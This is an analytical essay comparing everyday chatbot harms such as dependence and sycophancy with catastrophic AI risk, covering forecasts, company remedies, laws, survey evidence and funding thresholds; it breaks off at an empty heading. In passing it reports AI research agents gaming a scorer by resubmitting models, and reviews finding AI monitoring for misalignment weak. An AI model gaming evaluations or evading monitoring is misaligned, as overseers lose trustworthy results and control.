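Forecasters' dates differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development substantially. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much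 later dates for artificial general intelligence, from a panel that includes superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
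| Artificial general intelligence | AI on public sale beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90 per cent or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |

An AI company could reach the first milestone privately, and its customers might not notice for months. The institute's definition covers every desk job, limits the cost and requires a product that anyone can buy. The institute also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which adds delay. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 would therefore remain even if the two groups agreed about the pace of research. These differences can't explain most of the gap, because the AI Futures Project also gives a substantial chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028.

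The 2050 figure assumes that such a system arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent, which implies a roughly 40 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so none of these milestones is equivalent to it. The institute asked the panel a more relevant question, which was where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on a ten-point scale of technological importance, with electricity as an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. Experts gave an average probability of 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10. If the industrial revolution is at the same level as agriculture, experts think there is about a one in three chance that AI will have been transformative by 2040, ten years before their median date for general intelligence.

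### How far to trust the dates

The November forecast relies heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model. They then projected the trend forwards in several ways, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and the middle of 2028.

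The estimate concerns one company, and some of the projections use its staff's reports of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors but doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

The group's record gives reasons both to take it seriously and to be cautious. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Since his forecast moved this much in a few months, it may well move again, in either direction.

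But the panel's forecasts had begun to go out of date before they were published. The panel answered the survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, months before METR's estimate. The experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, AI had made most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year, so the panel's later dates deserve less weight than its size and expertise would suggest.

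### Less time for harm and less time to learn

A short period before transformative AI would limit both how much harm today's chatbots can do and what anybody could do about it. Suppose people lose 2 million years of healthy life every year to dependence on chatbots until transformative AI arrives. One remedy is available now and would remove a tenth of the loss. A better one would remove half, but researchers need three years to develop it.

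| Years until transformative AI | Total loss without a remedy | Saved by the remedy available now | Saved by the better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 0.2 million | 0 |
| 4 | 8 million | 0.8 million | 1 million |
| 24 | 48 million | 4.8 million | 21 million |

The research is clearly the better investment if there are 24 years left, but with one year left it achieves nothing, and even a modest remedy is better if companies can adopt it at once. The short forecast therefore weakens the case for long studies of dependence more than the case for simple product changes. It also leaves less time for research on preventing catastrophes, so it doesn't by itself settle whether a funder should support work on dependence or on catastrophes.

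The harm may continue after transformative AI arrives, contrary to the assumption in the table. People could become even more attached to more capable companions, in which case research that came too late for today's users would still help later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were mostly optimistic about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but 68 per cent of them expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, as did 51 per cent of superforecasters.

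People also learn from everyday harms how to handle larger ones, for example by finding out which warnings a company ignored. If this learning takes about three years, as it did for chatbots, people will have the lessons from agents released in September 2026 by around September 2029. That is early enough if the panel is right, but too late if the AI Futures Project is right. People learn faster from conspicuous failures, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but researchers could still be collecting evidence on those that develop slowly, such as growing dependence, when very different systems replace the ones they are studying.

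## What has reduced these harms so far

Companies have retrained models and added reminders and parental controls, and governments have passed laws, without waiting for better evidence. These measures reduce harm only if someone adopts them, they change how chatbots or their users behave, and that change leaves people better off. Most of the published evidence covers only adoption or behaviour. The main exceptions are the randomised trials in which people used a less flattering chatbot or gave up AI for two weeks, and most of the benefits were small.

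### Training models to flatter less

Developers can measure one kind of sycophancy fairly easily. They ask a model a question, mention that the user believes a wrong answer, and count how often the model gives in. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, included this among ten failures that they asked AI agents to reduce in small open models. Others included deception, social bias and privacy violations. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked like this:

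1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the failure.
2. Five more each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
3. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests, and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
4. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

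The score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closes. If a model kept its answer when challenged on 60 of 100 questions before training and on 70 afterwards, the training closed a quarter of the gap.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a first result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours would cost $960, while one researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the processors used for training.

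To reduce sycophancy, nearly all the agents' methods collected answers in which the model had not given in to the user, and trained it to produce more like them. In two full runs that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, this closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. The agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of their attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but none of the methods the team reports came from cheating.

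It is unclear how much this would help someone who depends on a chatbot. A model can hold firm on facts and still assure a user that her sister is to blame for their quarrel. The team also checked the models in simulated conversations, but these lasted at most five turns, while dependence builds up over weeks. None of the ten failures was emotional dependence. The agents need a test that gives a score within minutes, which is too little time to find out whether a user has stopped seeing friends.

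The method may work on larger models. In an early study, an agent running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures. The released model, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

The evidence that less flattery helps people comes from separate experiments, by Cheng and colleagues on quarrels and by Ibrahim and colleagues on social satisfaction. These results make training against sycophancy one of the better-supported remedies. A company could test whether this training helps users by giving the retrained model to randomly chosen users and following them for a few months.

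Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that chatbots make users think, or encourage them to leave. Neither idea has been tested, and the two researchers see no economic reason for companies to adopt either, especially the second. The results for people who asked for hints in the fractions experiment weakly support the first idea, but a student who wants the answer may switch to a chatbot that gives it.

### OpenAI's figures for emotional reliance

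In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, including those who seemed too attached to it. If a user says they prefer talking to AI, for example, the model should answer kindly but encourage them to spend time with other people. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. The company published three comparisons for emotional reliance.

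| What OpenAI compared | Result for the updated model |
|---|---|
| Replies in real use that fell short of its guidelines | About 80% fewer than with the August version |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, scored automatically | 97% acceptable, up from 50% |
| 507 replies rated by clinicians | 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o |

The clinicians' figure is probably the most informative, though it is the least impressive. The automatic scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's own guidelines, which the company had trained it to follow. Clinicians could apply their own judgement, although they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across the mental health topics. Their figure also includes any improvement that came with the first version of GPT-5, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o.

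According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the difficult test around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that made just as many mistakes, but in different conversations, would score higher on such a test. The rise from 50 to 97 per cent is too large to be explained by this alone, but some of it may not reflect real improvement.

After the update, the model's accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 46 to 44 per cent, and its rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 per cent. OpenAI changed the model's behaviour in several other areas at the same time, so the work on emotional reliance may not be the cause.

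All these figures describe ChatGPT's replies. The company did not compare the share of users who showed signs of heightened attachment before and after the update. That share should fall if better replies make people less dependent. The company could publish it every few months, using the same detection method each time.

A later feature addresses danger that builds up across several conversations. ChatGPT can keep a short safety summary of earlier warning signs and use it when the person returns. OpenAI reports that in internal tests, users of everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so this protection seems to have little downside for ordinary users. For now it covers only self-harm and harm to others, though dependence would be a natural addition.

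### When a safer chatbot feels like a loss

A change meant to protect users can also hurt them. Boles describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates. In the first, in February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to children. The change also affected adult subscribers in other countries, and some took it as a romantic rejection. The second was the August 2025 release of GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering than GPT-4o.

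| Update | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 is less sycophantic and avoids unhealthy emotional reliance. After its release, people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Both accounts can be true, because removing what made people too attached also removes something they valued. After complaints, OpenAI restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o within days.

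The study cannot show how many users grieved or for how long. People who post on these forums are probably more attached than most users, those who were upset had more reason to post, and the researchers analysed what people wrote without assessing anyone clinically. The reaction was weaker on the ChatGPT forum, possibly because OpenAI had announced its update in advance. But Replika is a more intimate product, which could explain the difference by itself.

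This kind of grief affects only people who are already attached, so a company can make a new companion less clingy without causing it. For existing users, the company could make the change gradually and test whether that hurts less. De Freitas does not regard attachment to an AI as a problem in itself, and thinks it can make people more resilient. If he is right, a company should focus on changing harmful behaviour, such as guilt-tripping people who say goodbye, and keep as much of the companion's character as it can.

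### Limits, reminders and parental controls

Among remedies that don't change the model, self-imposed limits have the best trial evidence, though it comes from social media. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, a tool for setting daily limits reduced use modestly, but even people who were paid to make much larger cuts gained little in well-being. Limits may also be harder to keep on a general-purpose chatbot, because someone who has used up the day's allowance on conversation may still need the chatbot for work.

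OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but its announcement gives no figures on whether users take them. There is also little evidence that its parental controls reduce harm. OpenAI introduced the controls on 29 September 2025, according to *Friend or Tool?* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, and they let parents restrict what ChatGPT tells a teenager about dieting, sexuality, body image or risky activities. They can help only if the parent knows about the account and the teenager uses that account.

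### Laws on companion chatbots

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 1119* (2026), companies must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must tell people they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be children to take a break, and they must take steps to prevent sexual content for those users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

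New York's law took effect in November 2025. It also requires a procedure for suicidal users, and companies must remind users of any age, at least every three hours, that the companion is not human.

Reminders this infrequent will miss many heavy users. A boy who talks to a companion chatbot from 11 p.m. to 1:30 a.m., for example, never receives one. Judging by Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the disclosure probably won't weaken the effect of flattery, but it could still help someone who has begun to believe that a chatbot is conscious.

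On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed a stricter law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law imposes time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. The version legislators considered in June limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the setting. It also banned "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, and defined sycophancy partly by whether its main purpose or effect was to increase engagement. A prosecutor might need a company's internal test results to prove a violation under a definition like that.

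SB 243's protections for children apply only when a company knows that the user is a child. Adam's Law closes that gap by requiring companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The second option avoids unreliable age checks, but it would restrict adults too.

Another law the governor signed the same day requires social media platforms to stop offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16, or to keep those users out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged a veto, arguing that the definition was so broad that the law would amount to a full ban for under-16s. NetChoice, a technology trade group, is challenging a separate California law on mental health warning labels, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media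 Warning Law*. It says the labels would unconstitutionally force companies to speak for the government. Such cases can delay a measure for years after legislators pass it.

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Law | Status | Compliance | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion chatbots | In force since November 2025 | No official figures yet | None yet |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Companies' annual reports begin in July 2027 | None yet |
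| California, Adam's Law | Signed September 2026 | Too early | Too early |
| California, addictive features | Signed September 2026 | Too early | Too early |
| EU, nudification apps | Applies from 2 December 2026 | Too early | Too early |
| Australia, under-16 accounts | In force since December 2025 | Partial | None after three months |

The reports due under SB 243 will include the number of times a company referred users to crisis services. That figure could rise because more users are in danger or because the company has become better at noticing them, so it alone will not show whether the law works.

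### Europe's rules and the American verdicts

The European Union has gone further on specific designs and products. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, broke the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok can respond to the finding, which does not itself require any changes.

The EU's ban on nudification apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, is three days old. Its effect should be easier to measure than that of a rule on dependence, because a victim can recognise a fake picture of herself and report it. But reports could also fall because people had moved to apps run from outside Europe and were sharing the pictures privately.

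American courts have punished companies for past designs. The $6 million verdict against Meta and Google in Los Angeles came in March 2026. That same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Neither sum is large for companies of this size, so the verdicts will reduce harm mainly if fear of many similar cases leads companies to redesign their products. Researchers could look for that effect by comparing the features companies offer teenagers before and after the verdicts.

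### Australia's test of an age limit

Australia has the most informative record, although its law covers social media accounts, not chatbots. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. By mid-January they had restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). This is evidence that platforms complied, but it is a poor measure of how many children left, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones.

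eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents from just before the limit until about three months after it.

| Survey result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
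| Children who thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress, well-being and self-reported problematic use did not change significantly. About two-thirds of the children said the law had not affected them, 20 per cent reported a negative effect and 12 per cent a positive one.

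The survey could have missed a benefit from keeping children off social media, because most of them stayed on it. If losing an account improved a child's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, the average would rise by only 0.02 with about one child in ten losing theirs. The smallest change in average scores that eSafety found significant was 0.09. The survey also had no comparison group, and its first round came at the end of the school year, when children may feel and behave differently. The regulator considers it too early to judge the policy.

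A separate study of 408 adolescents, published in the *British Medical Journal*, had similar results. Xinhua reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) that more than 85 per cent of under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds.

Few children needed much ingenuity to keep their accounts. When eSafety asked children why they still had accounts, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said it had wrongly estimated their age. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that some platforms also let children repeat the same age check until they passed. If a check wrongly passes a 15-year-old one time in five, and each attempt is independent, about two-thirds of 15-year-olds will pass within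 five attempts.

The Australian government has responded with tougher enforcement. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a bill in June proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. In October the communications minister said the regulator was using new powers to prepare a court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The regulator had not yet filed the case, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta says it has removed more than 750,000 accounts, and wants app stores or operating systems to check ages instead.

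Better enforcement might still improve mental health only modestly. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that broad reviews have found only small links between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

The most encouraging result is that a smaller share of children thought those without social media were missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues found that many students stay on Instagram mainly because others do, and a rule for everyone can ease that pressure in a way that one family's rule cannot. So few accounts had closed that public discussion of the law may have caused the shift. The fall in parents' awareness is worrying, because a child who hides an account may also hide what happens on it.

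The survey also checked whether children had turned to chatbots instead, and found "no statistically significant change" in chatbot use, as Holt (2026) notes in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*. Most children were still on social media, so few had reason to look for a substitute. If enforcement improves, the later rounds of the survey will better test whether an age limit on one product pushes children towards another.

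## Are everyday harms easier to reduce than catastrophic risks?

Everyday harms as a group are probably easier to reduce than catastrophic risks, mainly because researchers can see whether a remedy worked and one country can act without waiting for others. Remedies for everyday harms have mostly had small or unmeasured effects so far, but that counts against them only if work on catastrophic risks does better. Dependence on chatbots is harder to reduce than most everyday harms. Even if it is easier to reduce than the risk of a catastrophe, it may have to be several times easier before a funder should choose it.

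### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked the same panel about both kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

The survey covered the 24 types of risk in *The AI Risk Repository*. For each type they knew about, experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths, and level 4 covers higher numbers up to a million. The score is the average level, weighted by the points. In the example in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, which produces a score of 2.55.

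Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The average score for every risk was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower with mitigation. The chance of a catastrophe fell most for some of the risks where it started high.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
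|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | About 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | About 58% |

Overreliance on AI started lower on the severity scale, and its score also fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Experts still gave it a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe after mitigation.

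Saeri and colleagues say their design can't show whether these figures mean that catastrophic risks are easier to reduce. Experts may think that the worst risks respond better to effort or that mitigation of those risks has already begun, or the scores may have fallen further simply because they had further to fall. For example, if mitigation moves every risk a fifth of the way to the bottom of the scale, a risk that starts at 3.5 falls by 0.5 points and one that starts at 3 falls by 0.4, although mitigation works equally well on both.

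Another problem with the scale is that the score falls by 0.1 whether ten points move from "catastrophic" to "severe" or from "minor" to "negligible", though the first change could represent far more lives.

The survey also doesn't specify how much anyone spends on mitigation. Saeri and colleagues kept the mitigation scenario vague because they worried that a budget would skew the answers, so experts may have imagined policies with very different costs. Nobody can calculate tractability without knowing how much spending rises, and Saeri and colleagues say their study leaves tractability "untouched".

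### Eighth for concern, twentieth for severity

When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, overreliance ranked eighth. It ranked twentieth for severity, which only experts on each risk rated. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that they care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss, environmental damage and loss of privacy, but omits loneliness, mental illness and lost skills. If a million people drifted away from their friends, the harm would barely register on the scale unless some of them died or lost money. The low ranking is therefore poor evidence that dependence matters little.

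In their written comments, some experts explained why overreliance could be hard to reduce. One thought it "evolves silently" and becomes very difficult to reverse once institutions have adopted it. Another pointed out that a business that licenses a model can ignore effective safeguards. A third observed that people stop being suspicious of a system that is nearly always right, which suggests that more accurate chatbots could make overreliance worse. These are individual opinions, but the last is a good reason not to expect ordinary product improvements to solve the problem.

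### Finding out whether a remedy worked

A company can test a change to its chatbot on randomly chosen users. The results would come slowly and be imprecise, but the company could find out that a remedy had failed and try another.

Even careful reviewers struggle to confirm that catastrophic risks are low. Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its own models, and METR has reviewed parts of them using some non-public material. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) also published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

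In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's later claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

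If the risk is low because models are limited, the money spent on safeguards may have achieved little so far, and the main reason for reassurance will disappear as models improve. The safeguards could still be good, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe doesn't test them. But a funder can't tell what the last $100 million achieved from the fact that nothing terrible has happened.

### Methods and motives

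Neither everyday harms nor catastrophic risks have a powerful remedy that lacks only funding. Training against sycophancy and tools for limiting use have helped modestly with everyday harms. Catastrophic risks vary more in how easy they are to reduce. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, and AI laboratories can use better security to protect their models from theft. But nobody has a reliable way to control a system much more capable than people. One of Saeri and colleagues' experts complained that "we have no unified theory" of how AI systems might acquire goals of their own.

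An imperfect remedy also helps more against an everyday harm than against a catastrophic risk. If a change to a chatbot protects nine in ten of the users the chatbot would otherwise have hurt, it removes nine-tenths of the harm. But if thieves make ten independent attempts to steal a dangerous model, and the security system has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

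Companies' incentives make both everyday harms and catastrophic risks harder to reduce. Peter Slattery, who worked on the survey, thinks competition leaves laboratories and governments with too little reason to slow down or invest in safety (MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026)). Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes him calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Companies that make AI companions face the same pressure from rivals whose products encourage more attachment.

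In one respect, companies have weaker incentives to reduce users' dependence on AI than to reduce catastrophic risk. Companies may profit from the speed that makes a catastrophe more likely, but not from the catastrophe, and businesses that buy AI agents have their own reasons to want agents that don't deceive them. Some companion apps, however, profit from heavy use itself. A rule that applied to every company would remove the competitive disadvantage of acting first, but the whole industry could still lose revenue and would have reason to lobby against the rule.

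### Politics at home and abroad

Two measures from September 2026 show how differently politicians can treat the two kinds of risk. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The senator's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. A week later, California's governor signed Adam's Law, a companion chatbot bill that OpenAI supported.

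If Congress doesn't pass the federal bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Adam's Law regulates a product while the federal bill would stop an industry's main line of research. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court could decide that this definition covers models already on sale. On the day of the bill's announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model the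 company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

Modest laws on catastrophic risk can pass. In September 2025, California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Publicity helps efforts to reduce both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. Adam's Law is named after a boy who died, and Common Dreams reports that the federal bill was a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Political support is probably easier to win for reducing everyday harms, but passing a law doesn't necessarily reduce harm, and California's chatbot laws have not yet produced a measured benefit.

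Everyday harms have a clearer advantage in that reducing them depends less on international agreement. Australia set its age limit for social media without a treaty. Some children will find foreign apps that ignore it, but if the policy works, it will still better protect the others. By contrast, if one country restricts AI with dangerous capabilities, the world may still be at risk from countries that don't, as MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes. The federal bill would therefore direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

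National rules can still do a lot to reduce catastrophic risks as long as only a few countries host the most capable AI developers. For example, better security at an American laboratory makes its models harder to steal, whatever other governments decide. International agreement matters most for measures that would slow a country's developers, because developers in rival countries could then overtake them.

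### Attempts to price digital harms

Effective altruists have made rough attempts to estimate the cost-effectiveness of reducing digital harms, as they do for malaria nets. These attempts concern video games and phones, but estimates for chatbots would face the same difficulties.

One idea is to fund games that people enjoy without getting hooked. One AI-generated estimate is that each million dollars would reach 100,000 to a million players, provide 50,000 to 500,000 hours of better play, and improve wellbeing by an amount worth $2 million to $20 million. That works out to half an hour per player, valued at $40 an hour. Few people would pay that much to swap one game for a better one, so the estimate looks far too generous. Even its author thought that bed nets do ten to a hundred times as much direct good.

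The author argued more broadly that small losses add up. If 2 billion people each waste half an hour a day on products that serve them badly, they lose 365 billion hours a year. A successful game might also make a profit, which its owners could spend on bed nets. Critics replied that many developers already try to make their games fun, that profits aren't guaranteed, and that players might get hooked on a different game. If four in five people who leave one addictive product move to another that is just as bad, helping each person costs five times as much as it would if none did.

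A separate proposal aimed to reduce young people's screen time by funding better research and campaigning for phone-free schools, but it didn't estimate the benefit per dollar. Critics doubted that charitable money would achieve much, since the problem is worst in rich countries, and pointed out that China has treated internet addiction as a public health issue for more than twenty years. They also objected to counting hours, because an hour of language flashcards isn't the same as an hour of scrolling. Time spent with chatbots varies in the same way, since a student might use one to practice or to avoid her friends.

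### What people already spend

Neglectedness depends on current spending, but nobody publishes reliable totals for everyday harms or catastrophic risks, so they have to be roughly estimated. If 3,000 people work on catastrophic risks from AI, in line with 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand, and each costs $200,000 a year including computing and office space, the field spends about $600 million a year. One large grant in the field is the $50 million over two years that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has committed to Kairos, which develops talent for AI safety.

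The $200 million that ten American philanthropies promised in 2023 was for many kinds of present harm, and at most a small part would have gone to work on dependence. Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten conference papers in 2025 on threats to users' thinking or mental health. At $500,000 each, they would have cost $5 million. Papers the search missed, trials by psychologists and companies' own work would raise the total, perhaps to $20 million. That figure is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, mostly because companies don't say what they spend.

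### How much easier dependence would have to be

With these figures, we can use the three-factor formula. The losses in the table are the invented ones from the earlier comparison, which were 2 million years of healthy life for dependence and an expected 400 million years for a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| Factor | Dependence on chatbots | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: years saved per percentage point solved | 20,000 | 4,000,000 |
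| Assumed current spending per year | $20 million | $600 million |
| Neglectedness: % more resources per extra $1 million | 5 | 0.167 |
| Tractability: percentage points solved per 1% more resources | *a* | *b* |
| Years saved per extra $1 million | 100,000 × *a* | 667,000 × *b* |

Even if dependence is easier to reduce than the catastrophe, funding it first is the better choice only if it is more than 6.7 times as tractable. This is because the catastrophe is 200 times as large, while dependence is 30 times as neglected, and 200 divided by 30 is about 6.7.

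The threshold changes when the assumptions do.

| Change to the assumptions | How many times as tractable dependence must be |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 |
| The chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, not 1% | 0.67 |
| People already spend $200 million a year on dependence | 67 |
| People already spend $6 billion a year on the catastrophe | 0.67 |
| Each remedy for dependence works for five years, not one | 1.3 |
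| The catastrophe would also prevent 40 trillion years of future life | About 6,700 |

A figure below 1 means that work on dependence is the better choice even if it is somewhat less tractable. Someone who counts all future generations will almost never choose it, regardless of the trial results. For everyone else, the choice depends at least as much on the chance of catastrophe and on existing budgets as on which problem is easier.

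Applying the threshold in practice requires a value for *b*. In the earlier example, $100 million raised spending by 16.7 per cent and removed 0.1 per cent of the risk of catastrophe, so *b* is 0.006 and the ranking flips when *a* reaches 0.04. At that value of *a*, an extra $2 million for work on dependence, a 10 per cent increase, would remove 0.4 per cent of the harm, equivalent to protecting 80,000 of the 20 million people affected at $25 each.

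Nobody could provide counselling at that price. But a company can change its chatbot for everyone at once, so research or campaigning might reduce the harm that cheaply. A $2 million project would reach the threshold if it had a one in ten chance of persuading companies to make a change that removed 4 per cent of the harm. A benefit of that size is plausible given the trials of less flattering chatbots, though nobody has tested such a chatbot on people who are already dependent.

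The figure for the catastrophe is even less certain, because no experiment could confirm that $100 million removes a thousandth of the risk. The true value isn't necessarily low, but the uncertainty gives a funder a reason to spend a few million dollars on trials of remedies for dependence, even if catastrophe work looks better now. If the trials fail, the funder can stop and move the rest of the money, which is much harder with a project whose results nobody can check.

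Other everyday harms would need their own calculations. A ban on nudification apps is probably more tractable than a campaign against dependence, because its effects are easier to measure. Bias and misinformation are less neglected because they already have large research fields. A funder who treats everyday harms as a single problem when comparing them with catastrophe could miss the best option among them.

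### Remedies that serve both

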